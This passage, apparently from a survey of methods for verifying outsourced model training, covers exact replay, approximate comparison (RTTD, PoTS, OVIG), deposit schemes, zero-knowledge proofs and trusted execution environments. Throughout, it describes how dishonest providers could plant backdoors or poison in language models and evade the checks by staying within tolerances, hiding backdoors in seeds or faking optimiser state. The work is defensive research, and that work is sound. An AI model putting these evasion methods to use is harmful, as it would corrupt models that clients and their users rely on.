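| Model and task | GPU | Extra time compared with ordinary software |
|---|---|---|
| DistilBERT (66 million parameters), training | T4 | 258% |
| DistilBERT, training | A100 | 312% |
| Llama-1B, training | T4 | 374% |
| Llama-1B, training | A100 | 67% |
| Llama-8B, fine-tuning a small set of added weights | A100 | 126% |

With two providers, the client pays for all of this twice. Training Llama-1B would cost about 3.3 times as much as one ordinary run if done on A100s, and about 9.5 times as much on the older T4s. These tests used 32-bit numbers and a single GPU, whereas developers train large models on many GPUs and usually at lower precision.

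In *OPEN-1B*, Donaghy, Wilcox and colleagues (2026), also from Gensyn, removed both restrictions. They trained a language model with 1.61 billion parameters on 400 billion tokens, using 48 Nvidia H100 GPUs for about 28 days. Each GPU computes gradients for its share of the batch, and the cluster then adds these gradients together in an order that normally depends on the number of GPUs. The team fixed both this order and the order of the training data, so an auditor with one machine can work through the 48 shares one after another and get exactly the same gradient as the cluster. The machine can have a consumer Nvidia GPU, an Apple chip or only an ordinary processor. The team published the data, the training code, a checkpoint for every 100 steps and a hash for every step.

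At the speed the team measured on one machine with eight H100s, a single H100 would need about 15 minutes to repeat a typical step this way and nearly two and a half years to repeat all 80,957. Donaghy and colleagues therefore want many volunteers to check one step each. If the volunteers picked steps at random, it would take about 960,000 checks to cover every step, so they would have to divide the steps among themselves. At least one honest person would have to check each step, because a provider needs only one unchecked step to edit the weights.

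Exactness slowed training here too. On the full cluster, ordinary software processed 5.2 times as many tokens per second as the reproducible version, or 6.7 times as many when hashing is included. The gap would have been wider without the team's use of 8-bit numbers for most of the multiplications, which left the model with a slightly higher loss than the same design trained in 16 bits. Yao and colleagues object to exact replay because it gives up the fast libraries that chip makers have spent years refining and requires redesigning the parallel sums by hand. Su and colleagues, among others, accept approximate agreement instead.

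RepOps is also proprietary. An outsider who uses it to check OPEN-1B is checking Gensyn's model with Gensyn's software. A fault in the library would appear in both runs, so comparing the hashes would not reveal it.

### Copying the GPU's arithmetic

Badash and colleagues make the verifier imitate the provider's GPU, without changing the provider's software. Nvidia does not publish exactly how its matrix-multiplication units add and round, so the team worked it out by experiment. In one test, they gave the unit a few very large numbers that cancel out and some very small ones. The small numbers survive if the unit adds the large ones to each other first, but any small number added before the large ones have cancelled is lost to rounding. By repeating this with different groups of numbers, the team found the order of the additions.

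The team used the results to write a program that reproduces the unit's output on an ordinary processor. The program matched every bit in multiplications of 4,096 by 4,096 matrices, on three generations of Nvidia hardware and in three number formats. The provider loses no speed and only has to reveal which GPU it used.

So far this method covers matrix multiplication but not a complete training run, and an ordinary processor is far too slow to repeat a large one. But the method could suit a judge or referee, who may have to repeat only one operation. Another method is to calculate with integers, which a computer can add in any order without rounding. *Deterministic, Reproducible Inference in Exact Integer Arithmetic* (2026) reports identical output on different processors and GPUs, but for running a finished model rather than training one.

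### What is in use

The commercial use of exact re-execution is also in running models. In March 2026, Gensyn introduced its Reproducible Execution Environment, which runs a model and issues a receipt that anyone can use to run the model again and compare the output. According to Gensyn's documentation, the environment supports models with up to 72 billion parameters. Blockworks' *Gensyn Token Transparency Filing* describes its main application as settling bets on real-world events, where an AI model decides what happened. Gensyn has also built Judge, a product for evaluating AI models, on Verde.

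None of the tools in Gensyn's current documentation trains models. Its experiments in shared training ran on a test network, and the company no longer maintains them.

A new version of the product's software changed the last bits of one operation's results, so some older receipts no longer match when a user reruns them. Training records would have the same problem, so a client who may want to audit a model years later has to keep the exact software as well as the data and the hashes.

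### What exact replay catches and what it costs

When a replay must match exactly, the size of the tampering no longer matters. A few hundred poisoned documents might pass for numerical drift in an approximate replay, but in an exact one a single extra document changes the weights, and therefore the hash, unless rounding removes its effect. In that case the weights are the same as in an honest run and the document has done no harm. The same holds for a hidden second loss, an edit to the weights, a skipped step or a lower precision than agreed.

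All of this applies only to the steps the verifier repeats. As in any replay, the data, their order, the code and the seed must come from the agreement, not from the provider. Replay also does not detect poison in the agreed data.

The client has to pay for a slower first run and a complete second one, and must find someone honest to carry out the second. Replaying only a sample of the steps is cheaper, and exact agreement makes the check of each replayed step conclusive, but the sample is as likely as before to miss a tampered step.

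Re-execution also exposes the training data, settings and starting weights to a second party. An auditor needs them to repeat the training, and in Verde every provider receives them. A hospital that hesitates to send patient records to one company may not want to send them to two. Providers also have secrets to protect, and Srivastava and colleagues point out that a company that fine-tunes a closed model, as OpenAI does, can be audited only by someone it is willing to show the weights to.

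## Approximate comparison of repeated training

Exact replay requires slower software or large rounding logs. A verifier can instead let providers train with their usual software, measure how far honest runs drift apart, and flag any result that differs by more than that. Proof-of-Learning worked this way, and attackers exploited its fixed tolerance. Later systems change what the verifier compares and how it decides which differences are normal.

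### Comparing providers with each other

Jia and colleagues designed a method called Replicate Training To Detect (RTTD) for clients with little computing power. The client hires a main provider to train the model in segments of k steps and downloads the weights after each segment. For m segments chosen at random, the client also sends the starting weights and the instructions to n − 1 other providers. It then has n versions of each chosen segment and checks whether the main provider's version fits with the others.

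The method compares how the models behave, using a measure called Zest. Zest takes a set of reference images, hides different parts of each one, and records how the model labels the altered images. For each reference image, it fits a linear formula whose coefficients show how much each part contributes to the model's answer. The coefficients for all the images form the model's signature, and the distance between two models depends on the angle between their signatures.

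Honest providers should return models that behave alike, while a backdoored model should differ from the honest models and from models with other backdoors. Suppose there are 16 providers and the client assumes that at least eight are honest. The 16 models form 120 pairs, of which at least 28 contain two honest models. The client sorts the distances between the models in each pair, finds the 28 consecutive values with the smallest variance, and assumes these come from honest pairs. If the main provider is honest, at least seven of its 15 distances should resemble those 28. The client checks this with a Kolmogorov–Smirnov test, which measures how much the distributions of two samples differ, and rejects the provider if a difference that large would arise by chance less than 1% of the time.

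In the main experiment, the providers trained ResNet-20, a small image classifier, on CIFAR-10. Each repeated a 2,000-step segment halfway through training. Eight were honest, and the other eight each planted a different backdoor. Three of the triggers were visible marks of different sizes, and most of the others were changes people would hardly notice, such as slight warping of the image. Where a strong backdoor would have lowered ordinary accuracy, the researchers weakened it until it worked only slightly better than guessing.

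Across this run and 14 variations, 239 of RTTD's 240 verdicts (99.6%) were correct. It caught every malicious provider, and its only mistake was flagging an honest one. It also judged all five providers correctly in a test with a text classifier. But Zest works only for classifiers, and Jia and colleagues knew of no suitable measure for models that generate text.

In some of these tests, the model already had a backdoor when the segment began. RTTD still cleared the honest providers because they had not tampered with the segment they were given. A provider that passes on one segment may therefore have planted a backdoor in an earlier segment that the client did not replicate.

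The method is less reliable at the start of training, when honest runs diverge most. Its accuracy was only 74% when training started from random initial weights. The researchers consider this a minor weakness because later training tends to remove a backdoor planted that early, as they confirmed for ResNet-20.

### Attackers who know about the comparison

Jia and colleagues also tried to defeat their own method. One attacker used a low learning rate so that the backdoored weights stayed close to the starting weights. This could evade a comparison of weights but not one based on Zest. Another attacker secretly trained an honest model and then trained the backdoored model to match its outputs on partly hidden images. This reduced the Zest distance, but never to the range of honest pairs, even when the attacker knew exactly which reference images the client would use.

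These results are encouraging, but the replication is expensive. If the main provider tampers with a single step in a run of T steps,

chance that the client replicates that step = m × k / T

extra training steps = m × k × (n − 1).

The example used to estimate RTTD's overhead has 45 segments of 2,000 steps, so T is 90,000. Replicating three segments with 16 providers adds 90,000 steps, which doubles the computation, and has a 6.7% chance of including the tampered step. With exact comparison, one additional provider could repeat the whole run in those 90,000 steps, although each step would take longer. RTTD needs more providers because each check has to establish what honest training looks like. All of these providers also receive the client's data.

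### When providers collude

RTTD does not need an honest majority, but only if the malicious providers do not collude and each plants a different backdoor. Under those conditions, about six honest providers were enough for 95% accuracy, even when there were 16 malicious ones.

If several providers return the same backdoored model, the distances between their models are close to zero. Suppose 8 of 15 providers do this, and the client looks for the 21 similar distances that seven honest providers would produce. The colluding providers supply 28 distances near zero, so the client will probably mistake them for the honest group and reject an honest main provider.

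The researchers tested a milder case with three providers, one of them malicious. The client sent the same job to each provider five times, and the malicious one returned the same backdoored model every time. RTTD detected the attack because ten of the 15 models came from the honest providers. The researchers warn that mistakes could become common once backdoored models make up half of the total.

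A client can't easily rule out collusion, since two brands may belong to the same company. The client could test providers on an invented job before hiring them, but a provider that behaves well in the test may cheat later.

### Checking only the last layers

A single auditor can remove the need for many providers, and *Pots* (Seddik, Souihi and colleagues, 2025) proposes a way to reduce the auditor's work. Its protocol, Proof-of-Training-Steps (PoTS), checks language models during training, so the client can stop a run as soon as a step fails. The provider hands over the weights from before and after a step, along with the batch and the settings. The auditor repeats the step but updates only the output layer, which turns the model's internal numbers into a score for each token in the vocabulary. The auditor rejects the step if the resulting layer is further from the provider's than honest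 repeats normally are from each other.

Freezing the early layers saves the auditor time because training software computes gradients from the last layer backwards and can stop almost immediately. For a single step, the shortcut should make no difference to the output layer, whose gradient depends only on the batch and the weights before the step. Over several steps, the provider's early layers change while the auditor's stay frozen. In tests on Llama, detection weakened as the number of steps between checks rose from one to four.

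Seddik and colleagues report that checking a step was sometimes three times faster than training it, for example with Falcon. This is probably close to the largest possible speedup, because the auditor must still run the whole batch through the model, which takes about a third of the computation of a training step.

The tests used four small models: Llama-3.2-1B, Falcon3-1B, and the 0.5B and 1.5B versions of Qwen2.5. The attacker poisoned at least 10% of a batch, either to make the model refuse ordinary requests or to make it obey harmful ones when the trigger appeared. At 10% poison, the change in the output layer was visible in Falcon and both Qwen models. In Llama it became visible only at 50%, but checking a few more layers made the attack easier to detect. On the smaller Qwen model, the auditor also detected a provider that reported one step but secretly ran up to three more.

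The attacks in these tests were fairly crude. After one training step on 25% poisoned data, Llama refused 88% of requests with the trigger but also 32% of those without it, which a client would soon notice. According to the paper's summary, poison made up "up to 10%" of the data, but 10% was the lowest rate tested. A provider that spread its poison over a long run could put much less than that in each batch.

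PoTS also assumes that the auditor has the same hardware as the provider. The two results can then often match exactly, so the auditor may not need a tolerance. Because the auditor compares only the last layers, the method doesn't suit LoRA, a form of fine-tuning that saves compute by training a small set of added weights and usually leaves the output layer unchanged. The auditor can also miss a change confined to earlier layers, so it would help to check all the weights occasionally.

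### Comparing gradients

OVIG, the system of Su and colleagues, allows the verifier to use different hardware from the provider's. The provider saves and commits to a checkpoint every s steps, and a committee repeats the training for a random sample of the intervals between checkpoints. At the end of each sampled interval, a committee member computes the gradient of the agreed loss at its own weights and at the provider's, using the same batch, and compares the two gradients.

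If the two sets of weights differ by a small amount d, then

difference between gradients ≈ H × d,

where H, the Hessian, describes how fast the gradient changes as each weight changes. Suppose the loss is 50a² + 0.01b² for a model with two weights, a and b. Changing a by 0.001 alters its gradient by 0.1, but the same change in b alters its gradient by only 0.00002. Measuring the distance between the weights would treat the two changes as equal, whereas comparing gradients gives much more importance to the one that affects the loss.

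A large model has millions of gradient values, so a single limit on their total difference could miss a few large differences. OVIG therefore sorts the differences by size and sets a separate limit at each of 23 percentiles, from the 1st to the 100th. The limits come from the largest differences recorded when a short, honest training run is replayed on several types of GPU. OVIG's experiments used ten types from Nvidia and AMD, and its attack tests tripled the measured limits as a safety margin. Yao and colleagues had earlier calibrated percentile limits in a similar way for the individual operations of a trained model.

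Limits set on the first 100 steps of a run, before they were tripled, wrongly rejected at most 0.433% of the next 3,000 honest steps. Tripled limits from one task had an average false-rejection rate of 0.055% on another, but the rate reached 1.1% for limits set on mathematics problems and applied to general instructions. At 1.1% per stretch, an audit of 25 stretches would reject an honest provider about 24% of the time, compared with 1.4% at the average rate. A client should therefore calibrate the limits on its own task.

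Differences between honest training runs tend to be largest early in training. Setting the allowed difference at that stage makes false alarms less likely later, but it also lets a dishonest provider deviate more than later honest differences would justify.

### How OVIG performed against attacks

Su and colleagues first tested OVIG against four kinds of cheating on two language models, an image classifier and an image generator. The provider left out a tenth of each batch, reused an old gradient, trained in 16 bits instead of 32, or altered the input data. OVIG caught every tampered stretch of training and rejected no honest ones. On average, the differences were at least 700 times the limits.

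The fifth attack was harder to detect because the provider knew the check's limits and stayed within them. The test used 100 inputs that the model answered correctly but for which a wrong answer scored almost as high. At each training step, the provider pushed the model towards the wrong answers as strongly as the check would allow. The attack changed none of these answers under OVIG, but without a check it changed 86% of them in the language model Qwen3-4B and all of them in the classifiers ResNet-152 and BERT-large.

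Each of the earlier schemes tested against the same attack failed in at least one setting. On Qwen3-4B, the attack changed 86% of the answers under the memorisation test of Choi and colleagues, and 64% under RTTD with six honest providers. Measuring the distance between weights, as Proof-of-Learning does, worked for Qwen3-4B when the verifier checked single steps but became much less effective over longer stretches. The table shows the share of chosen answers that the attack changed under this check. OVIG kept that share at 0% in every case.

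| Model | Stretches of 1 step | 10 steps | 100 steps | 2,000 steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERT-large | 2% | 4% | 5% | 11% |
| Qwen3-4B | 0% | 5% | 13% | 100% |
| ResNet-152 | 60% | 100% | 100% | 100% |

This comparison is somewhat unfair to the older schemes. They were tested in simplified versions, and Zest had to be adapted to a language model. The attack also changed particular answers where the model was already almost evenly split between options, whereas RTTD was originally tested on backdoors. Still, the results show that a model can pass a test of general behaviour after someone has deliberately changed a few of its answers.

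OVIG's overhead is modest. For a fine-tuning run of a million steps, with 2,000 steps in each stretch and 5% of the stretches audited, it added 14.3% to the computation, not counting calibration. The provider had to store about 50 gigabytes, instead of the roughly 100 terabytes needed to save every step. But the run trained only 24.9 million of the model's 4 billion parameters, and training more would require more storage.

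The 0% success rates apply only to stretches that the committee repeats. In this example it repeats 25 of 500, so a provider that tampers with one stretch has a 95% chance of escaping detection.

### Deposits as a deterrent

OVIG tries to make such a gamble unprofitable. The provider pays a deposit, which it gets back with its fee if the audit finds nothing wrong. If any audited stretch fails, it loses both. Su and colleagues show that cheating does not pay if

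deposit > (cost saved + (1 − p) × V) ÷ (p − f) − fee.

Here p is the chance that the audit catches the cheat, f is the chance that it wrongly rejects an honest provider, and V is whatever else the provider gains if the cheat succeeds. The formula requires p to be greater than f.

Suppose the fee is $1,000 and f is 0.5%. A provider that skips 100 of the 500 stretches might save $200, but an audit of 25 stretches will catch it more than 99% of the time. The formula gives a negative number, so the risk of losing the fee is enough to deter the provider.

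Suppose the provider tampers with one stretch to plant a backdoor in the bank's loan model and can sell the secret for $1 million. The provider saves nothing on training, and p is only 5%. The deposit would have to be more than $21 million. With a 0.5% chance of being wrongly rejected, an honest provider would expect to lose over $100,000 on a $1,000 job, so no honest provider would accept these terms. The client also has no reliable way to estimate what a backdoor would be worth.

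Su and colleagues calculate much smaller deposits for their own example. The provider needs to deposit about $2,436 if the committee audits 1% of the stretches, $493 at 5% and $256 at 10%. Deposits of this size may discourage a provider from skimping on the training, but not from planting a valuable backdoor.

*Proof-of-Learning with Incentive Security* (Zhao, Chen and colleagues, 2024) had earlier proposed using penalties to deter cheats instead of trying to catch them all. Its main guarantee is that a provider cannot profit by cheating to save computation. The scheme specifies the random seeds in advance and allows only a very small tolerance for rounding, which prevents the known spoofs of Proof-of-Learning.

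They also address the verifier's dilemma. If cheating is rare, a verifier can save money by approving everything without checking, and nobody is likely to notice. Their scheme's rewards make checking worthwhile even when every provider is honest. OVIG instead assumes that most committee members do their work.

### Whether a harmful change must look unusual

All three systems assume that harmful training produces an unusual result. Jia and colleagues argue that a backdoor by definition alters a model's overall behaviour. But the signature backdoor of Goldwasser and colleagues is a counterexample, because nobody without the key can efficiently find an input on which the backdoored and honest models disagree. Zest compares models' answers to inputs that the client chooses, so it could not distinguish the backdoored model from the honest one.

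Comparing weights has a different weakness, which is that even a small change in the weights can add a backdoor. *How to Inject Backdoors with Better Consistency* (2021) explains mathematically why backdoored weights can lie very close to clean ones, and why training tends to find them there.

Comparing gradients can also miss a backdoor, because the verifier computes them on ordinary training data. The neurons that Hong and colleagues edited by hand stayed almost inactive on clean inputs, so changing them may barely affect these gradients. Su and colleagues claim only to detect tampering that is visible in the gradients, and did not test edits of this kind. A verifier would be safer comparing the weights as well, since an edit that barely changes the gradients may still change the weights more than rounding would.

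### Many small changes

Tampering that is harmless in one step could add up over a long run. In OVIG's language-model test, 100 steps of hidden tampering typically closed only about 1/70,000 of the gap between the right answer and the wrong one. If the effect grew in proportion to the number of steps, a million steps would close about 14% of the gap. This is a rough estimate for one attack, but it suggests that tight limits can contain even a long series of small changes.

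*Towards TEE-Certified DP* (Ge, Qu et al., 2026) limits the total difference directly. It covers training with differential privacy, which caps each example's influence on an update and adds noise so that the model reveals little about any one person. An untrusted GPU computes the gradients, and a protected processor repeats a randomly chosen tenth of the steps. In honest runs, the two results usually differ very little, but a few differences are about ten times larger. A single limit on each step's difference would therefore either reject honest runs or let a cheat make fairly large changes at every step.

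In their solution, the verifier keeps a running total of the small differences it finds and stops the run if the total exceeds a fixed budget. It recomputes larger differences at higher precision and limits how many of those it will accept. Because the GPU must submit its result before the steps to check are drawn at random, the method can also bound the differences in unchecked steps. For GPT-2, there is at most a 5% chance that tolerated differences add up to more than 9.5 times the largest gradient the GPU may submit in a single step without the verifier stopping the run.

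This added 4.4% to 14.9% to the training time on language tasks. The bound does not show how much harm a cheat could do within the budget. In the data-ordering attack of Shumailov and colleagues, the model often learned the backdoor within five batches, so the equivalent of 9.5 full steps may be enough for some attacks, although the added noise might weaken them.

Higher numerical precision reduces the differences between honest runs, which makes it harder to hide an attack among them. *Trusting What You Cannot See* (2026) found that these differences in 16-bit bfloat16 were large enough to conceal an attack on a finished model's internal calculations. The paper recommends at least 32-bit precision for checks on running models.

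### What the repeated run takes for granted

Even a perfect comparison can fail if the verifier starts from false information. Many optimisers keep a running average of past gradients, called momentum, and use it in every update. Suppose the rule is

new momentum = 0.9 × old momentum + gradient.

If the old momentum is 0.2 and the gradient is 0.1, the new momentum is 0.28. If the provider falsely records the old momentum as 5, the new momentum is 4.6, and a verifier who starts from the same record will also get 4.6. The verifier could discover that the 5 was false only by repeating the previous stretch of training.

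Su and colleagues check the optimiser state at the end of each repeated stretch of training, but they exclude attacks aimed directly at that state from their security claims. Ge and colleagues avoid this problem by keeping the optimiser state in the protected processor. Liu and Sharma's per-step fingerprints also cover the optimiser state, so a provider could not change it unnoticed between steps.

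A verifier who accepts the provider's random numbers will reproduce any backdoor hidden in them, such as the random-feature backdoor of Goldwasser and colleagues. OVIG prevents this if the client publishes the seeds before training. In RTTD, the client can choose the initial weights, but the providers in the experiments used different seeds. Jia and colleagues expect a backdoor planted by reordering the data to stand out from honest runs, but they did not test one. PoTS offers less protection because the auditor repeats the step on whatever batch the provider reports.

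A client that supplies a seed must also make sure that the software uses it properly. *One RNG to Rule Them All* (2026), a study of machine-learning frameworks, found insecure practices such as setting the seed from a fixed string or the system clock. The study also introduced a tool that finds such code and enforces safer random-number generation while the software runs, but testing the numbers during a run slows the software considerably.

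## Cryptographic proofs and trusted hardware

Checks that repeat the training need a second party with suitable hardware, and that party sees the client's data. With a zero-knowledge proof of training, the provider delivers a proof along with the weights, and a verifier can check it without repeating the training or seeing the data. Trusted hardware isolates the training inside a chip, which then signs a statement of what it ran. This takes much less computation than producing a zero-knowledge proof.

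### One training step as equations

The provider commits to the data set and the initial weights, then trains the model and keeps every intermediate number. It then proves that these numbers satisfy a long list of equations, called constraints, that describe the agreed calculation.

Suppose a model has a single weight w and predicts w × x for an example with input x and correct answer y. If the loss is half the squared error and the learning rate is 0.1, one step of gradient descent gives four constraints:

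prediction = w × x

error = prediction − y

gradient = error × x

new w = w − 0.1 × gradient

With w = 0.5, x = 2 and y = 3, the prediction is 1, the error is −2, the gradient is −4 and the new weight is 0.9. A provider that wanted a new weight of 1.5 would have to claim a gradient of −10, but that would break the third constraint, because −2 × 2 is −4, not −10. The provider could satisfy all four constraints by changing x or y, but the commitment to the data prevents that.

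Proof systems work with whole numbers, so the provider multiplies each value by a fixed scale and rounds it. *Verifiable Fine-Tuning for LLMs* (Akgül, Borg and colleagues, 2025) uses a scale of 16,384 by default, which keeps 14 binary digits after the point and turns 0.9 into 14,746.

Some functions are awkward to express with additions and multiplications. One is softmax, which turns a language model's scores into probabilities. For these functions, the provider proves that each input-output pair appears in a public table of correct pairs. *zkLoRA* (Liao, Wang and colleagues, 2025) splits each softmax input into five parts and looks each part up in a table with 65,536 rows.

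### Checking billions of equations at once

A training step of a large model involves trillions of multiplications, too many for the client to check one by one. But each number in a matrix product is a sum, and a method called sumcheck lets the client check a large sum with very little work.

For example, a provider might claim that the numbers 3, 1, 4 and 2 add up to 10. A formula f gives these numbers as f(0,0), f(0,1), f(1,0) and f(1,1), and extends them to other inputs. The provider sends the formula g(a) = 4 + 2a, which should equal f(a,0) + f(a,1). The verifier checks that g(0) + g(1) = 4 + 6 = 10. It then picks a random number r, usually neither 0 nor 1, and asks the provider to prove that f(r,0) + f(r,1) = g(r). Another round reduces this two-term sum to a single value of f, which the verifier checks against the commitment.

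If the provider had claimed a total of 11, it would have needed a different formula for g. Two different straight lines meet at most once, so the false total passes the round only if r is the point where they meet. Liao and colleagues choose r from about 2²⁵⁴ possible numbers, so this practically never happens. Each round halves the number of terms, so a sum of a billion terms takes 30 rounds.

Their bound on the chance of accepting a false step is

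(m × d + C) ÷ 2²⁵⁴ + chance of breaking the commitment,

where m is the number of rounds, d is the highest power in the formulas and C is the number of values looked up in tables. Even with a trillion lookups, the first part is below 1 in 10⁶⁴. The verifier does not have to be online to pick the random numbers, because the provider derives them by hashing everything it has sent so far.

"Zero-knowledge" means the verifier learns nothing except that the claim is true. More precisely, someone without the secret data and weights could simulate a conversation that no efficient test can distinguish from the real one. This property matters most when the verifier is an outsider, such as an auditor checking a model trained on hospital records. The proof does not hide the records from the provider, which needs them to train the model.

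### Joining the proofs of many steps

A proof for each step is inconvenient for the client if the run is long. For a model with 7 billion parameters, Liao and colleagues' commitments take up 183 megabytes per step, and checking a step takes 2.2 seconds. For a run of 10,000 steps, the client would have to download 1.8 terabytes and spend about six hours checking.

Recursive proofs let the provider combine many proofs about a training run into one. Checking a proof is itself a calculation, so the provider can turn it into constraints and prove that it did the check correctly. Suppose one proof covers the step from checkpoint 0 to checkpoint 1, and another covers the step from 1 to 2. The provider makes a new proof that both are valid and that the first ends with the same hash of the weights that the second begins with. The client then needs only the new proof. Joining proofs in pairs reduces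 10,000 of them to one in 14 rounds.

*Zero-Knowledge Proofs of Training for Deep Neural Networks* (Abbaszadeh, Pappas and colleagues, 2024) describes Kaizen, a system that instead updates a single proof as training goes on. After every step, the provider has a proof that covers the whole run so far. It is always 1.63 megabytes and takes 130 milliseconds to check.

### What the proofs cost

These proofs require little work from the client but an enormous amount from the provider. According to Liang and colleagues, early practical systems, such as one by Garg and colleagues in 2023, handled only simple models like logistic regression. Kaizen extended proofs to a 10-million-parameter version of VGG-11, an image classifier, and took 15 minutes to prove each training step of 16 images. The first version of the paper, from February 2024, gave 22 minutes, so both figures are in circulation. Akgül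 and colleagues cite another early system, zkDL, which saved work by exploiting the structure of neural networks.

Later systems prove LoRA fine-tuning of language models. In LoRA, a setting called the rank determines how many weights are added. For *Infrastructure for Verifiable AI*, Xia, Xu and Wang (2026) ran Liao and colleagues' software themselves. The table gives the time per step multiplied by 10,000.

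| System | What one step trains | Proving time per step | 10,000 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Abbaszadeh and colleagues | Image classifier, 10 million parameters | 15 minutes | 104 days |
| Liao and colleagues, measured by Xia and colleagues | Added weights on a 7-billion-parameter model, 2,048 tokens | 253 seconds | 29 days |
| Akgül and colleagues | Added weights of rank 8, 2,048 tokens | 16.8 seconds | 47 hours |
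| Akgül and colleagues | Added weights of rank 16, 2,048 tokens | 31.2 seconds | 87 hours |

The runs in the table are short. At 16 images per step, 10,000 steps cover the 50,000 training images of CIFAR-10 only about three times. Akgül and colleagues' times are the most encouraging, but Xia and colleagues list the size of the base model behind those times as not reported, so it is hard to say how much of the improvement comes from a better method. The provider can prove many steps at once on different machines, which shortens the wait but does not reduce the total computation.

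Xia and colleagues say the 253 seconds is about 11,100 times as long as an ordinary training step, which is probably too high. An ordinary step would then take 0.023 seconds, but a 7-billion-parameter model needs about 27 trillion operations just to process 2,048 tokens once, and the GPU they used needs almost 0.09 seconds to do that many at top speed. The true ratio is more likely between 1,000 and 2,000, which fits the "three orders of magnitude" they quote elsewhere for this system.

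Proofs are slow partly because GPUs are designed for 8-bit and 16-bit numbers, whereas many proof systems use numbers of about 256 bits. The provider must also commit to every intermediate value. For one step of the 7-billion-parameter model, these values and other working data add up to about 2.9 terabytes of allocated memory. This fits on a single GPU only because the software handles one layer at a time.

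### Whether faster proofs are coming

Proving that a trained model processed an input has become much faster. In 2024, zkLLM took 803 seconds to prove that a 13-billion-parameter model had processed 2,048 tokens, about 2.5 tokens per second. In 2026, the company Attestable reported 53 tokens per second for a 31-billion-parameter model, on a newer GPU. Training is harder to prove because the proof must also cover the gradients and the update. Among the systems for fine-tuning language models that Xia and colleagues compare, none from 2026 takes less time per step than Akgül and colleagues'.

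Faster hardware for one part of the proof may not help much overall. One system made sumcheck nearly eight times faster on a GPU, but the whole proof became only 1.27 to 1.64 times faster because the commitments took most of the remaining time. Xia and colleagues also tried four software optimizations on zkLLM. Some helped and others made things worse, and the total time went from 29.1 to 29.0 seconds.

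A provider could reduce proving time further by committing to every step as it trains and proving only a random sample chosen afterwards. *A Framework for Cryptographic Verifiability of End-to-End AI Pipelines* (2025) describes two earlier systems, zkMLaaS and VeriML, that prove randomly chosen parts of a run. At 253 seconds per step, proving 1% of a 10,000-step run takes seven hours instead of 29 days. The proofs are as conclusive as before for the sampled steps, but the sample can miss tampering concentrated in a few steps.

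For simpler models, it is possible to avoid proving the steps at all. Tan, Gascón and colleagues (2025), in *Founding Zero-Knowledge Proofs of Training on Optimum Vicinity*, prove that the delivered model is close to the best possible one for the committed data. This works when the training problem is convex, meaning that the loss has no false low points in which training could get stuck. A standard inequality shows why such a proof can be short. If the loss curves upwards by at least μ in every direction, then

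distance from the best weights ≤ size of the gradient ÷ μ.

With a gradient of 0.001 and μ = 0.1, the weights are within 0.01 of the best ones, however the provider found them. The claim that Tan and colleagues prove is the same size regardless of the number of training steps. They developed the method mainly because it leaves the provider little to gain from choosing a convenient seed. The loan model could qualify if it were a logistic regression, but neural networks are not convex.

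### What the proof has to cover

A valid proof guarantees only the exact claim it was made for. The provider can tamper with anything the claim doesn't specify and still produce a valid proof.

| Left out of the claim | What the provider could do |
|---|---|
| Initial weights | Start from a model that already has a backdoor |
| Data | Add loan applications ending in 37 |
| Order of the examples | Choose clean batches whose gradients imitate those of poisoned ones |
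| Seed and its origin | Hide a backdoor in the random numbers |
| Code, including architecture and loss | Add a second loss or a built-in trigger detector |
| Number of steps and number format | Stop early or train at lower precision |
| Optimiser state | Start from a false momentum |
| Delivered weights | Prove one model and deliver another |

Su and colleagues' public task description covers most of this list, and a client could use a similar description for a proof. The client also has to know where each item came from, so it should check the hash of the data against its own files.

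The same is true of the base model, especially if the provider keeps its weights secret. Xia and colleagues describe an attack called Hollow-LLM, in which a provider chooses weights that make a large model equivalent to a much smaller one. The model has the promised architecture and number of parameters, and the proof is valid. A client can rule this out by requiring a base model with a published hash.

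A provider that wants to keep the order of its examples private can use Akgül and colleagues' method to prove that every example belongs to the committed data set without revealing which ones it used. Proving membership alone would not stop the data-ordering backdoor, since every example in that attack is genuine. The proof must also show that a random number generator chose the examples, using a seed that the provider did not pick. The client cannot check this in the method's private mode, because the seed stays secret. *PoT* (Sun and Zhang, 2023) requires published seeds, but publishing a seed does not show that it was chosen fairly.

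Fixing the code means the provider cannot keep its training procedure secret. According to *A Framework for Cryptographic Verifiability of End-to-End AI Pipelines*, a proof of training hides the data and the model but not the procedure, because anyone who checks the proof must know which procedure it covers. This suits rented compute, where the client wrote the procedure, but a provider that sells its own procedure may refuse to disclose it.

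The claim may also allow for rounding. Akgül and colleagues accept an update if each weight is within a small tolerance of the correct value, since their calculations use approximations. In principle, an attacker could exploit this tolerance by making many small changes in the same direction, as is possible with an approximate replay, but they did not test such an attack. A stricter proof would specify how to round each number and allow no other result.

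Finally, the client has to use the weights that the proof covers. If it receives the weights, it can check them by computing their commitment or hash and comparing it with the one in the proof. The proof covers the weights from the whole-number calculation, so if the provider trained in floating-point numbers and produced the proof from a separate whole-number run, the two models would differ. The client should take the proved version, although it may be slightly worse. Akgül and colleagues' approximations raised perplexity by 2% to 3%. If the provider hosts the model, the client still has to make sure that later answers come from the proved weights, as it does with a proved test score.

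Flawed software can undermine these guarantees. Xia and colleagues tested the public version of zkLLM and found that it did not tie the values of the weights to the claim, so the proof would still pass if someone changed them. A client relying on a proof of training should therefore have an expert test whether the proof software rejects altered weights, data and settings.

### Training inside trusted hardware

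A trusted execution environment is a protected area of a processor. The processor isolates a program inside it from everything else on the machine and encrypts the program's memory, so even the machine's administrator should be unable to read or change it. Intel and AMD build these environments into their server processors.

The client also needs to know what is running inside, which is the purpose of attestation:

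1. The processor hashes the program as it loads it.
2. The program reads the data, checks it against the client's hash and trains the model.
3. The program gives the processor the hashes of the data, the settings and the final weights.
4. The processor signs all the hashes with a secret key that is built into it or derived from one that is.
5. The client checks the signature using a certificate from the chip's maker.

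Trusted hardware offers the protection that Liu and Sharma's recording program needs. It can also hide the client's data from the provider, which a zero-knowledge proof cannot do. The client sends the data encrypted and releases the key only to an environment that has attested that it is running the right program.

Attestation has the same gaps as a proof if the signed statement is incomplete or the client does not know which code the hash identifies. The seed should again come from outside the program, because if the program generated a new seed at every start, the provider could keep restarting it until the result was one the provider liked.

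Laminator, which Duddu and colleagues introduced in 2024, uses attestation to produce "property cards" for models. A card is a signed statement of facts such as which data and settings produced a model, or how accurate it is. Akgül and colleagues combine such cards with their proofs. In their design, the protected environment attests to the program that selects the examples and to settings such as the rank. Most of the training data and calculations remain outside that environment, and the zero-knowledge proof covers the arithmetic.

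### Protected GPUs and their overhead

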